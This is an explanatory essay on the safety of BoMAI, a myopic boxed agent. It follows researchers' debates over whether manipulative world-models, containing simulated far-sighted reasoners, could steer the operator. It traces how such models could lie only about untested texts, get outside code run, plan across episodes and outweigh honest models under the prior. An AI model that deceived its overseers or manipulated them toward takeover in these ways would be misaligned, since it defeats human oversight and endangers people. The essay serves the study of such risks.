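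A model could also estimate the outside effects itself, using memory when it is idle. The tape has to be long enough for the most demanding moment of an episode. Suppose μ needs 7,000 cells to store the state of the room, including the fan, and up to 3,000 more as working space while it computes the next state. Whenever those 3,000 cells are free, a model could use them for a rough calculation of the outside effects. The prior doesn't penalize the extra running time. The calculation can be crude because the model only has to predict the results of the actions BoMAI actually takes to be accurate, and nobody tampers with anything after those actions.

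The extra instructions would need more internal states, but these add very little to Space(ν). Going from 1 million states to 1.1 million adds only 0.14 cells. The prior also penalizes the extra states separately, but this penalty doesn't grow as β shrinks. If the model also leaves out the fan, it saves 1,000 cells and needs much less space than μ. It would then be a dangerous exception to the assumption.

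But such a model wouldn't necessarily rank first. Removing its calculation of outside events gives a slightly smaller, harmless model that makes the same on-policy predictions, so a harsh enough penalty on memory would favor the harmless one. A better theorem might compare each dangerous model with its harmless counterpart instead of comparing every model with μ. This would require proving that every dangerous model has a smaller harmless counterpart, which is a version of the original intuition that allows for approximation.

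### Models that skip some of the actions

Another commenter on the early 2019 version described a model that saves resources by not simulating every action. It predicts correctly for any action that the mentor might take. For other actions, it can return an empty observation and a reward of 0, as long as it is right about the action to which it gives the highest reward. The model can therefore get BoMAI to choose any action that is at least as good as the mentor's best. The commenter worried that such a model might contain something with its own goals, which would choose the action to suit them.

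Cohen replied that the penalty, then on computation time, counted only the computation for actions that BoMAI takes. He also argued that the model would be excluded if it chose which actions to favor by their effects on the outside world, because its rewards would then depend on outside events, and that it would be benign if it chose them in some other way. The commenter answered that Cohen was thinking of models that give BoMAI bad incentives, whereas the worry was about a model that manipulates BoMAI.

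Cohen's reply about on-policy computation doesn't apply to the memory penalty. A model's tape has the same length whatever BoMAI does, so μ needs enough cells for whichever possible on-screen message takes the most memory to process, even if that message never appears. A model that returns 0 for such messages may work with a shorter tape.

His argument about outside effects has a gap in either version, because a forecast of what an action will do is not an effect of the action. Between episodes, when memory use is not counted, a model could forecast how each possible plan would change the outside world. It could then copy a short list of favored plans to the bounded tape and give a reward of 0 to everything else, except what the mentor might do. The next episode's rewards would depend on a list made before the episode began, not on any outside event that BoMAI's actions cause.

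This model is benign if "the entered reward for permitted actions, and 0 for all others" counts as a feature, regardless of how the list of permitted actions was chosen. Otherwise, the model is non-benign and may need less memory than μ. The theorem doesn't rule out BoMAI planning with it in either case.

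## Far-sighted reasoners inside a myopic agent's world-model

The sealed room and the single-episode objective limit what BoMAI can gain from influencing the outside world, but not what simulated inhabitants can gain. If those inhabitants control BoMAI's world-model, they can choose the text that the operator reads.

### Two horizons

At the start of episode i, BoMAI looks for the policy that maximizes

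V = E[ r(i, 0) + r(i, 1) + … + r(i, m − 1) ],

where r(i, j) is the reward at timestep j and m is the number of timesteps in an episode. Rewards from episode i + 1 don't appear in the sum, so BoMAI would not give up 0.01 now for any amount later. *Open Problems with Myopia* calls such agents "time-limited myopic" and gives the example of an agent that imitates a person. It would never suggest a simple plan today just to make the person easier to imitate tomorrow.

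The expectation E comes from the MAP model, and nothing limits the horizon of reasoners inside that model. The machine that computes a world-model keeps the contents of its work tapes from one episode to the next. Between two episodes, it can simulate a civilization for a trillion years without lowering the model's prior weight. The inhabitants can keep records of everything BoMAI has done and plan for episodes centuries away.

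Wei Dai worried that the leading model in BoMAI, the agent proposed in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, might be an "alien superintelligence" that predicts the operator well, then makes BoMAI show a text that hacks the operator's mind, and then takes over our universe. Cohen's largest prize, $120, went to Dai for arguing that such a model could have a short description.

### How the inhabitants reach the outside world

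The inhabitants' influence would travel in five steps:

1. Before an episode, the inhabitants decide which text they want the operator to read.
2. They control the model's output so that it predicts a higher reward for this text than for any other.
3. BoMAI finds the policy with the highest predicted reward, which is to show this text.
4. The operator reads it and enters a reply and a reward.
5. The episode ends, the operator leaves the room, and what they have read influences what they do.

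The inhabitants have limited information about the room because the machine reads BoMAI's actions from a tape but only predicts the operator's replies and never reads the real ones. Cohen suggested that the inhabitants should act as if their earlier predictions were largely correct, because otherwise nothing they do matters. This fits the way BoMAI uses a world-model, since it predicts the next reply using only the runs of the machine whose earlier outputs match the real history.

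The room doesn't block any of these steps, because it keeps information inside only until the episode ends, and the world-model's inhabitants can wait. BoMAI would be pointless if the operator could never take new knowledge out of the room. Cohen told Dai that effects outside the room are "the only reason it's useful".

Myopia doesn't block the route either, because BoMAI doesn't have to value anything that happens after the episode. Outside events still can't increase BoMAI's current reward, but the inhabitants use its predicted rewards to control what it writes, rather than trying to earn that reward.

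Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to learn early on that it gets no more reward after the door opens, and they argue that this belief is enough to make it unambitious. But the inhabitants have no reason to dispute this belief, because their model can correctly predict zero reward after the door opens and still favor the text they want.

Manipulation by simulated inhabitants is also more dangerous than the accidental manipulation that Cohen and Dai discussed. Cohen's reassurance was that BoMAI doesn't optimize for a catastrophe outside the room. Simulated inhabitants might optimize for one, and they would then have a reason to teach the operator whatever would bring it about.

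### One episode with two possible messages

Suppose an operator asks for a plan for a cancer study, and BoMAI can show either text A or text B. The operator then gives ten rewards, each 0 or 1. Text A is a good plan. Text B is nearly as good but includes computer code that the inhabitants want people outside to run.

| Source of the predictions | Expected reward for A | Expected reward for B | Text BoMAI shows |
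|---|---|---|---|
| True environment | 7.4 | 7.1 | A |
| Manipulative model that overstates B | 7.4 | 7.9 | B |
| Manipulative model that understates A | 6.0 | 7.1 | B |

The operator's rewards are evidence against the model that overstates B. Each reward is 1 with probability 0.71, but the model assigns this probability 0.79. Over ten rewards, the model loses only 0.26 bits on average relative to the true environment. If it started ten bits ahead, it could overstate B by this much for about 39 episodes before losing its lead, and the operator might run the code after the first episode.

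The model that understates the reward for A is not penalized, because BoMAI shows B and the operator gives B exactly the reward the model predicted. The operator sees no sign that anything is wrong. Only the mentor could expose the lie, by writing A in an exploratory episode, so the inhabitants would lie only about texts that the mentor would never write.

### What the definition of "benign" has to exclude

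The definition requires that a model's rewards match some real-world feature and that this feature not depend on outside events caused by the current episode's actions.

The tampered-memory model fails the second condition, but a manipulative model can meet it. Its inhabitants may favor B because they expect the operator to run the code, but the predicted reward doesn't depend on whether the operator does.

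The first condition therefore has to exclude manipulative models. In the example, it excludes them because one model's reward for B and the other's reward for A don't match what the operator would enter. This works only if the definition doesn't count contrived functions as real-world features, since such functions can match almost any model.

The first condition covers all timesteps, including future ones, so a model whose inhabitants would tell their first lie in episode 5,000 is already non-benign in episode 1. The model is benign if its inhabitants would never lie, whatever BoMAI did. This makes sense because it would give the same reward predictions as a model without inhabitants.

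Calling a model non-benign doesn't stop BoMAI from planning with it. If the inhabitants keep overstating B, the convergence theorem ensures that their model eventually stops being the top-ranked model. If they only understate A, their model can be perfectly accurate on-policy. The proof then relies on the Space Requirements Assumption, which is that the model must use more memory during an episode than the true environment does.

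A manipulative model may well not need the extra memory, since the inhabitants can do their planning between episodes.

Dai wasn't sure which of the 2019 assumptions his example would violate. Cohen pointed to the one he later renamed the No Grue Assumption. Without that assumption, the proof excludes manipulative models only if they use more memory, so the risk also depends on how much prior weight those models have.

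### Running an episode again

BoMAI's safety also depends on its treating each episode as separate. Cohen answered the worry about rerunning episode 117 by saying that no world-model has an episode happen twice. This is true, but it leaves open which real events a model's single episode 117 describes. Suppose the original run earns a total reward of 3, and BoMAI's text leads people to repeat the episode on 99 other computers, with a reward of 10 each time. A world-model could treat the reward for episode 117 as the reward from a randomly chosen run. The expected reward would then be (3 + 99 × 10) / 100 = 9.93, which would give BoMAI a reason to arrange the repeats.

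This model has the same flaw as the tampered-memory model, so BoMAI's prior has to keep it from taking the lead.

Cohen remarked that BoMAI would rule the model out if two runs ever received different observations or rewards. On the original computer, such a difference would at least count against the model, which gave the total of 3 a probability of only 0.01 and so loses about 6.6 bits relative to a model that was certain of that total. But this loss comes only after BoMAI has shown the text. On the other 99 computers, the total of 10 is evidence for the model, because a model of the original operator would have predicted 3.

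Simulated inhabitants might want repeats for a different reason. Every extra copy of BoMAI that plans with their model gives them another way to influence our world. They could predict a high reward for a text that persuades people to run more copies, which doesn't require BoMAI to be uncertain about which copy it is.

### Cooperation between episodes

The other worry was that BoMAI might cooperate across episodes. Suppose it can use part of an episode to make the operator more generous in the next one, which lowers its current reward by 1 and raises its reward in the next episode by 3. If BoMAI normally earns 7 per episode and does this in every episode, it earns 7 − 1 + 3 = 9 in each episode after the first.

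| Did the previous episode help? | Reward if BoMAI helps the next episode | Reward if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 9 | 10 |
| No | 6 | 7 |

BoMAI always earns 1 more by not helping the next episode, because the previous episode's choice is part of the history, which BoMAI's formula treats as fixed. An agent with a different decision theory might reason that its earlier self thinks the same way, so helping now is a sign that it received help before. Cohen replies that BoMAI is a causal decision theorist, which rules out this reasoning.

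*IID vs Myopia* argues that an agent isn't really myopic if it can bargain with itself across separate decisions. A myopic agent therefore can't use a decision theory that would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. BoMAI meets this requirement whatever its prior, because of how it calculates the value of a policy. This makes Cohen's reply about cooperation more secure than his reply about repeated episodes.

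A commenter objected that a causal decision theorist may have reasons to create agents that follow a different decision theory. Another participant answered that BoMAI could do this only by sending a message to the operator, who couldn't build such an agent without leaving and ending the episode. BoMAI might create one inside the operator's mind, but it could then just as easily make the operator give it full reward.

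Cohen agreed and added, more tentatively, that a causal decision theorist has no reason to change its decision theory if its choice of policy affects the world only through its actions. BoMAI assumes this when it plans, so it makes the same decisions whether it plans the whole episode at the start or one step at a time.

But Cohen's reply covers only how BoMAI uses its world-model, not what the model predicts. BoMAI treats any reward the model predicts after an action as an effect of that action. A model could predict that whenever BoMAI helps the next episode, the operator gives more reward later in the current one. BoMAI would then help the next episode to increase its reward in the current one. If the extra reward never came, the model would lose posterior weight, but only after BoMAI had acted on its prediction.

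The question is harder for trained systems, because nobody writes down the formula they use to make decisions. Training that rewards a system one episode at a time might still produce one that reasons across episodes. *Non-myopia stories* describes hypothetical successive versions of a myopic stamp collector that trade with one another without communicating. The first version gets nothing from the deal but may still take part, because it thinks there may have been earlier versions that took part.

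Gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a neural network during training, works against deals that reduce short-term reward. *Non-myopia stories* gives two exceptions. Gradient descent can't correct a system that is no longer in training, and it reinforces a deal that increases reward. A deal could increase reward if it leads the system to behave well during training so that it can pursue other goals later.

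Bayes' rule is similarly limited as a check on simulated inhabitants, because it reduces a model's weight for predicting badly, not for containing reasoners with long-term goals. These reasoners can plan across BoMAI's episodes because they are present in every episode for as long as their model has the highest weight. In episode 116, they might choose a text that makes the operator trust BoMAI's advice about software. In episode 117, they might persuade the operator to bring in a colleague who manages a large computer network, and in episode 118 they could show them both the code. BoMAI would choose each text only for its predicted reward in that episode, while the inhabitants carried out a plan that spanned all three.

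## How much prior weight manipulative world-models receive

Between two world-models that predict equally well, BoMAI favors the one with more prior weight, so the danger from simulated inhabitants depends on how their model compares with its honest rivals under the prior. The cost of a model ν in bits is

cost(ν) = L(ν) + R(ν) · log₂(1/β).

L(ν) is the length of the model's description, and R(ν) is how much of the penalized resource (time or memory) the model uses per episode. Each extra bit of penalty halves the model's prior weight.

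Most of the arguments about how heavily the prior penalizes manipulative world-models come from an exchange between Cohen, Dai and Christiano in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, when the penalty was on computation time.

### A predictor with and without a betrayal

Dai pointed out that, as far as anyone knows, a classical computer needs exponentially more time to simulate a quantum system as the system grows. BoMAI's world-models are classical machines, so a time penalty would fall heavily on an honest simulation of the room's physics. The alien superintelligence that Dai worried about could avoid this penalty by inventing shortcuts for predicting the operator.

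Cohen answered by comparing two programs. Algorithm A is the method the superintelligence uses to predict the operator. Algorithm B simulates the superintelligence, which runs A and also works out when to betray its users. Because B does everything A does and more, it is slower, and A should be favored over it.

Dai replied that B could still be much shorter. A direct specification of A would have to contain every trick for approximating a human mind on a classical computer, while specifying a being that has a reason to invent those tricks might take far fewer bits. Speed would hardly matter if β were close enough to 1 for the true physics to become the leading model within a reasonable time. With β = 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, for example, a trillion extra steps add only 0.0014 bits to B's speed penalty.

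He compared this to a robot stranded on a planet without technology. The shortest program that gets it to another star is probably a general intelligence with a reason to go there. A program that listed the solution to every problem along the way could be much longer.

### Where a short predictor might come from

Cohen expected good prediction methods to have short descriptions of their own. He wrote that an efficient classical approximation of quantum physics, if one exists, probably has a "concise and lovely mathematical description". That description would be shorter than a program that runs the Game of Life until life evolves and discovers the same approximation.

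He also suggested that the inhabitants would in effect be using an improved universal prior, which gives more weight to data that somebody is trying to predict with a universal prior. This improvement is known as an anthropic update, and a program could contain it without containing any inhabitants.

Dai objected that the inhabitants would also look for worlds that they could take over and that were worth taking over. To predict a richer world than their own, they might need research equivalent to our physics, biology and neuroscience. Cohen conceded that Dai was "more or less right". He accepted that an honest program that selected the same worlds might be longer than the treacherous one, because selecting them only makes sense as preparation for a betrayal.

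Christiano made a more general argument. Suppose the laws of physics take n bits to write down, and a fast approximation of them takes far more, N bits. A program needs N bits to contain the approximation, but only about n bits to simulate a world whose inhabitants discover the laws and then derive the approximation.

Cohen's best reply was that an honest program can do this too, since it could contain the laws of physics and a procedure that searches for fast approximations to them. That program should be shorter than one that does the same science and then betrays, because it needs no code for the betrayal.

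Christiano agreed that such programs exist, but asked which search procedure they would use. Trying every approximation is easy to describe but far too slow. Almost any goal-directed reasoner would search well, because finding the approximation would help it get what it wants. He asked for a search procedure that no such reasoner could match in both speed and simplicity. Cohen didn't have a specific one, but he thought that powerful search methods tend to be simple. Neither view has a proof, and much of the dispute over description length depends on which is right.

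### The overhead of a simulated world

Cohen had a stronger case on running time. The inhabitants of a simulated world would have to run their predictor on a computer inside that world. He was 97% confident that this would at least double the running time, and 75% confident that life in a simulated world would cause an "egregious slowdown".

Christiano thought the simulated inhabitants could avoid nearly all of the slowdown from running inside the simulation. They could write a predictor, and the program could then hand control to their code, which would run as fast as any other code. A single memory bug in the simulated physics would be enough to allow the handover, which would add very little to the program's length. The program would still have to simulate the inhabitants, and he thought the computation this required probably ruled out whole alien civilizations but not "simpler scientists".

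This works only on a machine that can run newly written data as native code. Dai pointed out that some universal machines can't, and Christiano agreed. BoMAI's world-models can't either, because each is a separate Turing machine with a fixed table of instructions and has to interpret any code its inhabitants write.

Dai then suggested that the fixed table could already contain the routines that take up most of the running time. Cohen described a trade-off between overhead and program length. A short program that evolves life from simple laws has a huge overhead. Building routines into the table reduces the overhead but makes the program longer. Once the table contains the whole predictor, the program is just the predictor plus code for a betrayal, which is longer than the predictor alone.

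The reply was that building in the innermost part of one loop would save nearly all the time. If interpretation makes everything 1,000 times slower but one routine accounts for 99.9% of the work, building in that routine reduces the slowdown to a factor of about 2. Cohen asked for an example of such a routine, but nobody gave one before the discussion moved on.

### The one-in-five estimate

The loophole Christiano found in the early 2019 prior also helped inhabitants, who could do their thinking while a world-model's description was being prepared, a stage the time penalty did not cover. He thought they would probably take over long before the penalty had any effect.

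Cohen put the chance that manipulative world-models dominated this prior at "maybe 1/5". He called that very high for practical purposes and conceded the point. The figure was an intuition about a prior that he soon replaced, so it doesn't apply to BoMAI's final design. Christiano later said he had misunderstood a detail of the prior on which part of their argument about search procedures depended.

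Cohen and Christiano still disagreed about time penalties in general. Cohen thought that combining a time penalty with a MAP model would be "pretty devastating" to manipulators. Christiano saw good arguments for this only when the penalty is so harsh that simplicity no longer matters, because the prior then excludes every kind of reasoning. How harsh the penalty has to be depends on how hard the true physics is to compute.

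### Counting the bits

In 2021 Cohen responded to Christiano's 2016 post, arguing that manipulative models do not receive most of the weight in the universal prior. This prior weights models only by description length, with no penalty for time or memory use.

For the honest side, Cohen proposed a program that searches possible worlds for data on which important decisions depend. It outputs each data stream with probability proportional to its weight in the universal prior. The manipulators also concentrate on important data, so both programs need the same number of bits to single out our data stream, and these bits cancel. He estimated the rest as follows, where the ranges are his 50% intervals for what he would conclude after an hour's thought.

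| What the program has to specify | Best estimate (bits) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed inhabitants emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| The program's output has not yet begun | 18 | 10–30 |
| The inhabitants guess which output they control | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to imitate important data | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to betray its users | 5 | 1–12 |
| **Total for the inhabited program** | **96** | |
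| **Honest program that finds important data directly** | **30** | 18–100 |

On these figures, the honest program is ahead by 66 bits, a factor of about 7 × 10¹⁹.

The largest entry, 40 bits for guessing the output, was the most disputed. Cohen argued that the inhabitants have to guess the output rule because they can't see it. Suppose the machine has ten internal states and reads three tapes, each containing 0s and 1s. In each of the 80 combinations of state and symbols, the machine may write 0, write 1 or write nothing. That gives 3⁸⁰ possible rules, and the inhabitants can't work out which is correct, however intelligent they are. Picking one at random would take about 127 bits.

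Christiano replied that the inhabitants don't need to know the exact rule. Most rules produce nonsense rather than a camera's readings, so the inhabitants can ignore those and try to control the output of many of the remaining rules at once. In a Game of Life world, a rule that reads one particular hard drive has to be much more complex, whereas inhabitants who want their data to be read can put it where a simple rule would find it.

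A wrong guess about the decoding rule also does them no harm. Suppose they write out the real data so far, followed by a false 1. If the rule decodes their signal differently than they guessed, the output doesn't match the real data, and Bayes' rule eliminates that program. Any program that survives because it decoded the signal correctly also outputs the false 1.

Cohen withdrew his claim that the inhabitants know nothing about the output. They can infer that the rule is probably simple relative to their world, though he thought this gave them very little control. He lowered the estimate from 40 bits to 25.

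Christiano also suggested a different inhabited program that scans many possible worlds for signals that somebody deliberately made conspicuous. This would replace the table's first three entries. He thought it was simpler than scanning for important decisions, as Cohen's honest program does. Cohen agreed that it would save many bits, but said it would also need rules for reading the signals and choosing between them. Cohen tentatively guessed that the two scans were within 8 to 15 bits of each other.

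The remaining 20 bits are for the inhabitants' decisions, and imply that only about one civilization in a million attempts the manipulation. Christiano found this "surprisingly low but not totally indefensible". He added that a program that looks for deliberate signals can avoid most of the bits for the decision to send them. Cohen assigned 5 bits to the betrayal because he guessed that 31 of 32 civilizations that influence their output do so to survive, fearing that a wrong bit would end their simulation.

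The next table shows how the result changes. Its last three rows assume that scanning for signals takes 10 fewer bits than scanning for important decisions. Neither man proposed these totals.

| Assumptions | Inhabited | Honest | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's first estimates | 96 | 30 | Honest, by 66 bits |
| 25 bits for guessing the output | 81 | 30 | Honest, by 51 bits |
| Scan for signals, 20 bits for decisions | 40 | 30 | Honest, by 10 bits |
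| Scan for signals, 5 bits for the betrayal | 25 | 30 | Inhabited, by 5 bits |
| Scan for signals, decisions free | 20 | 30 | Inhabited, by 10 bits |

Once the inhabited program can scan for signals, the prior weight of manipulative world-models depends on how many hypothetical civilizations would want to manipulate strangers in other universes. No experiment can measure that number, and Cohen's ranges are wide enough that the weight could be large or small.

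### A sceptic reconsiders

Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, explains why he no longer rejects the argument outright. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* partly blames the prior's unintuitive notion of simplicity, whereas Wyeth blames the prior's failure to model itself as running on a computer inside the world it predicts.

Anyone who uses a predictor must live somewhere that supports intelligent life. The universal prior doesn't assume this, and treats readings from inside a star or a dust cloud as possible too. An honest model therefore has to use bits to specify an inhabited planet and a sensor that somebody uses. The manipulators' program can leave out most of this, because they imitate only data that decision-makers use, but it has to specify the physics of their own world. Wyeth couldn't tell which takes more bits, but he thought specifying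 the planet couldn't take many more, so any advantage for the manipulators should be small.

Dai argued that manipulators could gain a large advantage by running many simulations. Suppose their universe has the same laws as ours but different starting conditions, and they run a trillion simulations of our planet. If locating one simulation in their universe takes about as many bits as locating the real planet in ours, each simulation has about as much weight as the real planet, and together they have about a trillion times as much.

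Wyeth denied that running a trillion simulations gives the manipulators a trillion times the weight they would get from running one. Picking out one of a trillion otherwise identical simulations takes about 40 bits, which cancels the gain from their number. Dai's conclusion therefore depends on his assumption that locating a simulation takes as few bits as locating the real planet.

Wyeth also lists what the manipulators need:

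- Their world has to be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, because specifying a very late time takes extra bits.
- They need enormous computing power and a strong interest in other universes.
- They may have to coordinate with manipulators in other worlds, whom they can't simulate exactly.

He guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice. The list supports this guess, but he doesn't estimate any of the requirements in bits.

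In the discussion under Wyeth's post, one commenter proposed considering only programs below a fixed length and running time, which would preserve the usual limit on total prediction error. Another replied that the time limit would probably exclude our universe, which is "insanely compute inefficient". The leading program would then be whatever efficient predictor the search found, possibly one with goals. A predictor with goals could keep its total error within the limit and save its few false predictions for when they mattered most. Dai raised a similar worry in 2019.

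### Can manipulators combine their weight?

BoMAI uses a single MAP model, which gives it some protection that an agent using the Bayes mixture lacks. Cohen thought that inhabited models with a combined posterior weight of 1/10, or even 1/50, could take over the world through a mixture. With a MAP model, he argued, only the model with the highest posterior weight counts, so inhabited models can't combine their influence.

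Suppose an honest model has a posterior weight of 0.9 and ten inhabited models have 0.01 each. The honest model predicts a reward of 7.4 for text A and 7.1 for text B. The inhabitants of the other ten models all want the operator to read B, so those models predict 0 for A and 10 for B.

| Method | Predicted reward for A | Predicted reward for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes mixture | 6.66 | 7.39 | B |
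| MAP model | 7.4 | 7.1 | A |

In this example, a combined weight of 3% would be enough to change the mixture's choice.

Christiano wasn't convinced that MAP helps. Many programs have nearly the same length, and small accidents of the programming language decide which is shortest, so choosing the MAP model is a bit like drawing a model at random from the prior. An inhabited program is then more likely to be chosen if there are many of them, even though MAP doesn't add their weights together. If 1,000 inhabited programs and ten honest ones were each equally likely to be the shortest, MAP would choose an inhabited one about 99% of the time.

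This surprised Cohen, who had thought Christiano expected manipulators to have a large share of the weight only when counted together. The scanning program that Christiano described in 2021 further weakens Cohen's defence, because it combines signals from many worlds in a single model. If any inhabited model becomes the MAP model, no honest model can dilute its predictions.

### From a time penalty to a memory penalty

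BoMAI's final prior penalizes memory instead of time, so Cohen's argument that B gets less weight than A because B is slower no longer applies. B may need no more of the penalized memory than A, since its inhabitants can plan their betrayal between episodes.

Dai's argument from quantum mechanics also becomes weaker. It is a standard result in complexity theory that a classical computer with exponential time needs only a moderate amount of memory to simulate a quantum system, because it can add up the contributions of the system's possible histories one at a time instead of storing the whole quantum state. An honest simulation of the room would still need a great deal of memory, but not exponentially much.

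Christiano's argument about n and N bits still applies in a different form. The inhabitants can spend as long as they like between episodes looking for ways to predict the room with less memory. But the machine can't add what they discover to its fixed table, so it has to store their code on the bounded tape, where each cell it uses is penalized.

For example, suppose one memory cell stores one bit of code, and a set of memory-saving tricks takes 2,000 bits to write down and saves 5,000 cells. The three models make identical predictions, and the last four columns give each model's total penalty in bits for different values of β. These figures are invented.

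| Model | Description (bits) | Memory (cells) | β = 0.99 | β = 0.9 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, no tricks | 500 | 10,000 | **645** | 2,020 | 10,500 | 100,158 |
| Honest, tricks in its table | 2,500 | 5,000 | 2,572 | 3,260 | **7,500** | **52,329** |
| Inhabited, tricks on the tape | 560 | 7,000 | 661 | **1,624** | 7,560 | 70,320 |

The inhabited model has the most prior weight when β is between about 0.51 and 0.986. With a weaker penalty, the memory it saves doesn't make up for the 60 extra bits in its description. With a harsher one, a model gets more weight by storing the tricks in its table than on its tape. An inhabited model could also store them in its table, but if its inhabitants still added 60 bits, its prior weight would always be 60 bits lower than that of the honest model with the same tricks. Cohen is therefore most likely to be right when the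 penalty is harsh.

At intermediate values of β, an honest model could use a search procedure to find the same tricks and store them on the tape. It would outweigh the inhabited model if its description were shorter than 560 bits, but Cohen and Christiano left open whether it is.

In the 2019 discussion, Dai objected that designers who gradually relaxed a harsh penalty, as Cohen advised, could overshoot into the unsafe range. Cohen then suggested keeping the penalty harsh and excluding models that used too little computation. The designers would raise this minimum a little each episode until BoMAI reached human-level performance. The method assumes that a manipulative model needs at least some constant factor more computation than its honest counterpart. With a memory penalty, the two may need the same amount, and raising the minimum would then admit both together.

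## What the asymptotic theorem leaves open at finite times

BoMAI's safety theorem guarantees that, with high probability, BoMAI eventually stops planning with non-benign models for good. The theorem doesn't bound when this happens or how many earlier episodes use a non-benign model, and one such episode could be enough for a catastrophe.

### Why the theorem gives no date

The proof guarantees a benign model only after two thresholds, one for memory use and one for on-policy accuracy. A strong enough space penalty probably puts the memory threshold at the start, so only the accuracy threshold would delay the guarantee.

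That wait can be arbitrarily long, because the definition of accuracy covers the whole future. Hutter gives a minimal example in his 2009 paper on MAP prediction. One model predicts 1s forever, and the other predicts n 1s followed by 0s forever. Suppose the second model is true but the first has more prior weight. A MAP predictor then makes only one wrong prediction about the next symbol, but its forecast of the whole future is wrong for n steps. The prior weights put no limit on n, so knowing the exact prior weight of μ isn't enough to calculate when BoMAI's model will become accurate.

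Simulated inhabitants could exploit this. Suppose they predict truthfully until episode 5,000 and then lie. Their model isn't ε-accurate even in episode 1, because the definition counts the later lie. The Space Requirements Assumption therefore doesn't cover the model, which can lead for 5,000 episodes without making a false prediction. The theorem still holds, but the inhabitants in effect choose when its guarantee begins to apply.

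When someone asked Cohen in 2019 for a concrete bound on the waiting time, he mentioned an appendix and said he hadn't thought it through very carefully. The questioner also pointed out that the argument assumes people can run enough episodes without anything bad happening. Cohen agreed that the paper didn't seem to state this assumption.

### Christiano's objection

Christiano's objection in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* also assumes that people can run BoMAI for as long as the proof requires. He argues that models that act on false predictions would then eventually lose out through ordinary trial and error, making special machinery unnecessary. He was objecting to the amnesia drug, but the argument applies equally to the memory penalty that replaced it.

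When Cohen pointed out that experience doesn't test off-policy predictions, Christiano replied that it didn't matter which model ranked first as long as the models agreed about what BoMAI would observe. He noted that a bad model could still do harm by predicting low rewards for good plans, which BoMAI would then never try. If the mentor tried those plans, those episodes would expose the error.

Cohen wanted off-policy predictions to become benign "without ever being tested". Christiano thought the theorem established something weaker, and that it ruled out other sources of the same trouble only after enough time had passed.

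The two arguments have different conclusions. Christiano's argument implies that BoMAI eventually stops acting on false predictions. Theorem 5 states that the model itself becomes benign, whereas without the penalty BoMAI might plan with the tampered-memory model forever and never find a workable way to tamper.

However, the proof of Theorem 5 uses the memory penalty only against non-benign models that are already accurate. It eliminates small, inaccurate ones as Christiano describes, by letting them make wrong predictions. Cohen therefore achieves his stronger aim only for accurate models. Until the MAP model is accurate, BoMAI may act on dangerous false predictions under either argument.

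Both arguments also assume that nobody corrupts the computer's memory, so every attempt to tamper has to fail. A successful attempt would count as evidence for the wrong model. Suppose an episode has ten rewards, each 0 or 1, and honest work earns a 1 with probability 0.7. Under the tampered-memory model, BoMAI's plan has an 80% chance of changing all ten stored rewards to 1.

If the plan fails and BoMAI gets its usual mixture of 0s and 1s, the tampered-memory model loses 2.3 bits relative to the entered-reward model. If the plan works, BoMAI reads ten 1s from its memory. The entered-reward model gave this a probability of 2.8% and the tampered-memory model about 81%, so the tampered-memory model gains 4.8 bits. Trial and error can remove the tampered-memory model only if its plans don't work.

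### How many mistakes can happen first

Suppose BoMAI plans with a rival model that started with 2¹⁰⁰ times the prior weight of μ. If each false prediction halves the rival's weight relative to μ, the rival can make about 100 false predictions before the two weights are equal. A lead of 100 bits is not especially large, since it corresponds to about 12 characters of text.

The number of false predictions depends on how wrong each one is. The table compares the probabilities that the rival and μ gave to what happened.

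| Rival's probability as a share of μ's | Bits lost each time | False predictions before a 100-bit lead is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 100 |
| 84% | 0.25 | 400 |

The last row is close to the cancer-study example, in which a manipulative model predicted slightly too high a reward for text B and lost 0.26 bits per episode.

If each false prediction had an independent 1% chance of causing irreversible harm, 100 of them would have a 63% chance of causing it. Simulated inhabitants could save a one-bit lie for when it mattered most instead of relying on chance. The lie would only slightly reduce their model's posterior weight, because that reduction depends on how surprising the outcome was under the model, not how much damage the lie did.

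### Error limits for the mixture and for MAP

When one rival model stops being the most probable, another can take its place, so the total number of mistakes also depends on how an agent uses its models. *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) bounds the squared error in the predicted probabilities, summed over every possible next symbol. The expected total over the whole future is at most ln(1/w(μ)) for the Bayes mixture and 21/w(μ) for MAP, the same exponential gap as in Hutter's limits.

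BoMAI chooses one model before each episode, so the MAP limit applies to its on-policy predictions if we treat each possible episode as a single symbol.

Suppose w(μ) is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and call an episode bad if at least one predicted probability is off by more than 0.1. Each bad episode adds at least 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of bad episodes is at most about 6,900 for the mixture and 2.7 × 10³³ for MAP. At one episode per hour, those limits amount to about 290 days and 3 × 10²⁹ years of bad episodes. Bad episodes don't have to come first, so neither figure limits how late they can occur. As Poland and Hutter point out, the errors don't generally shrink steadily, so a limit on their sum gives no rate of convergence.

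The total error under MAP really can be proportional to 1/w(μ), so the limit isn't just the result of a loose proof. An example in the literature shows this, and it looks a lot like a queue of manipulative models. In a version that makes MAP do as badly as possible, the true sequence consists entirely of 1s, and there are 1,023 false models alongside the true one. The first false model predicts only 0s, the second predicts one 1 and then 0s, the third predicts two 1s and then 0s, and so on. All 1,024 models have nearly the same prior weight, but each false model has slightly more than the true one, and false models that go wrong sooner have slightly more than those that go wrong later.

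The MAP predictor uses the false models in order and makes 1,023 wrong predictions in a row. The mixture's probability for a 0 is only about 0.001 at step 1, because just one of the 1,024 models predicts it. It is still only 0.04 at step 1,000, when 25 models remain.

| | Bayes mixture | MAP |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on total squared error | 6.9 | 21,504 |
| Actual total in this example | 1.3 | 2,046 |

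A large total can also be fairly harmless. In another of Poland and Hutter's examples, the models are a fair coin and a series of coins ever closer to fair. The total is again proportional to 1/w(μ), but the squared error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of tosses, so the predictions are soon good enough for most purposes. Other researchers have proved that independent, identically distributed data always lead to this milder case, provided the prior weights fall quickly enough. Their result doesn't cover BoMAI, whose world-models can depend on the entire history and change their behaviour at any step.

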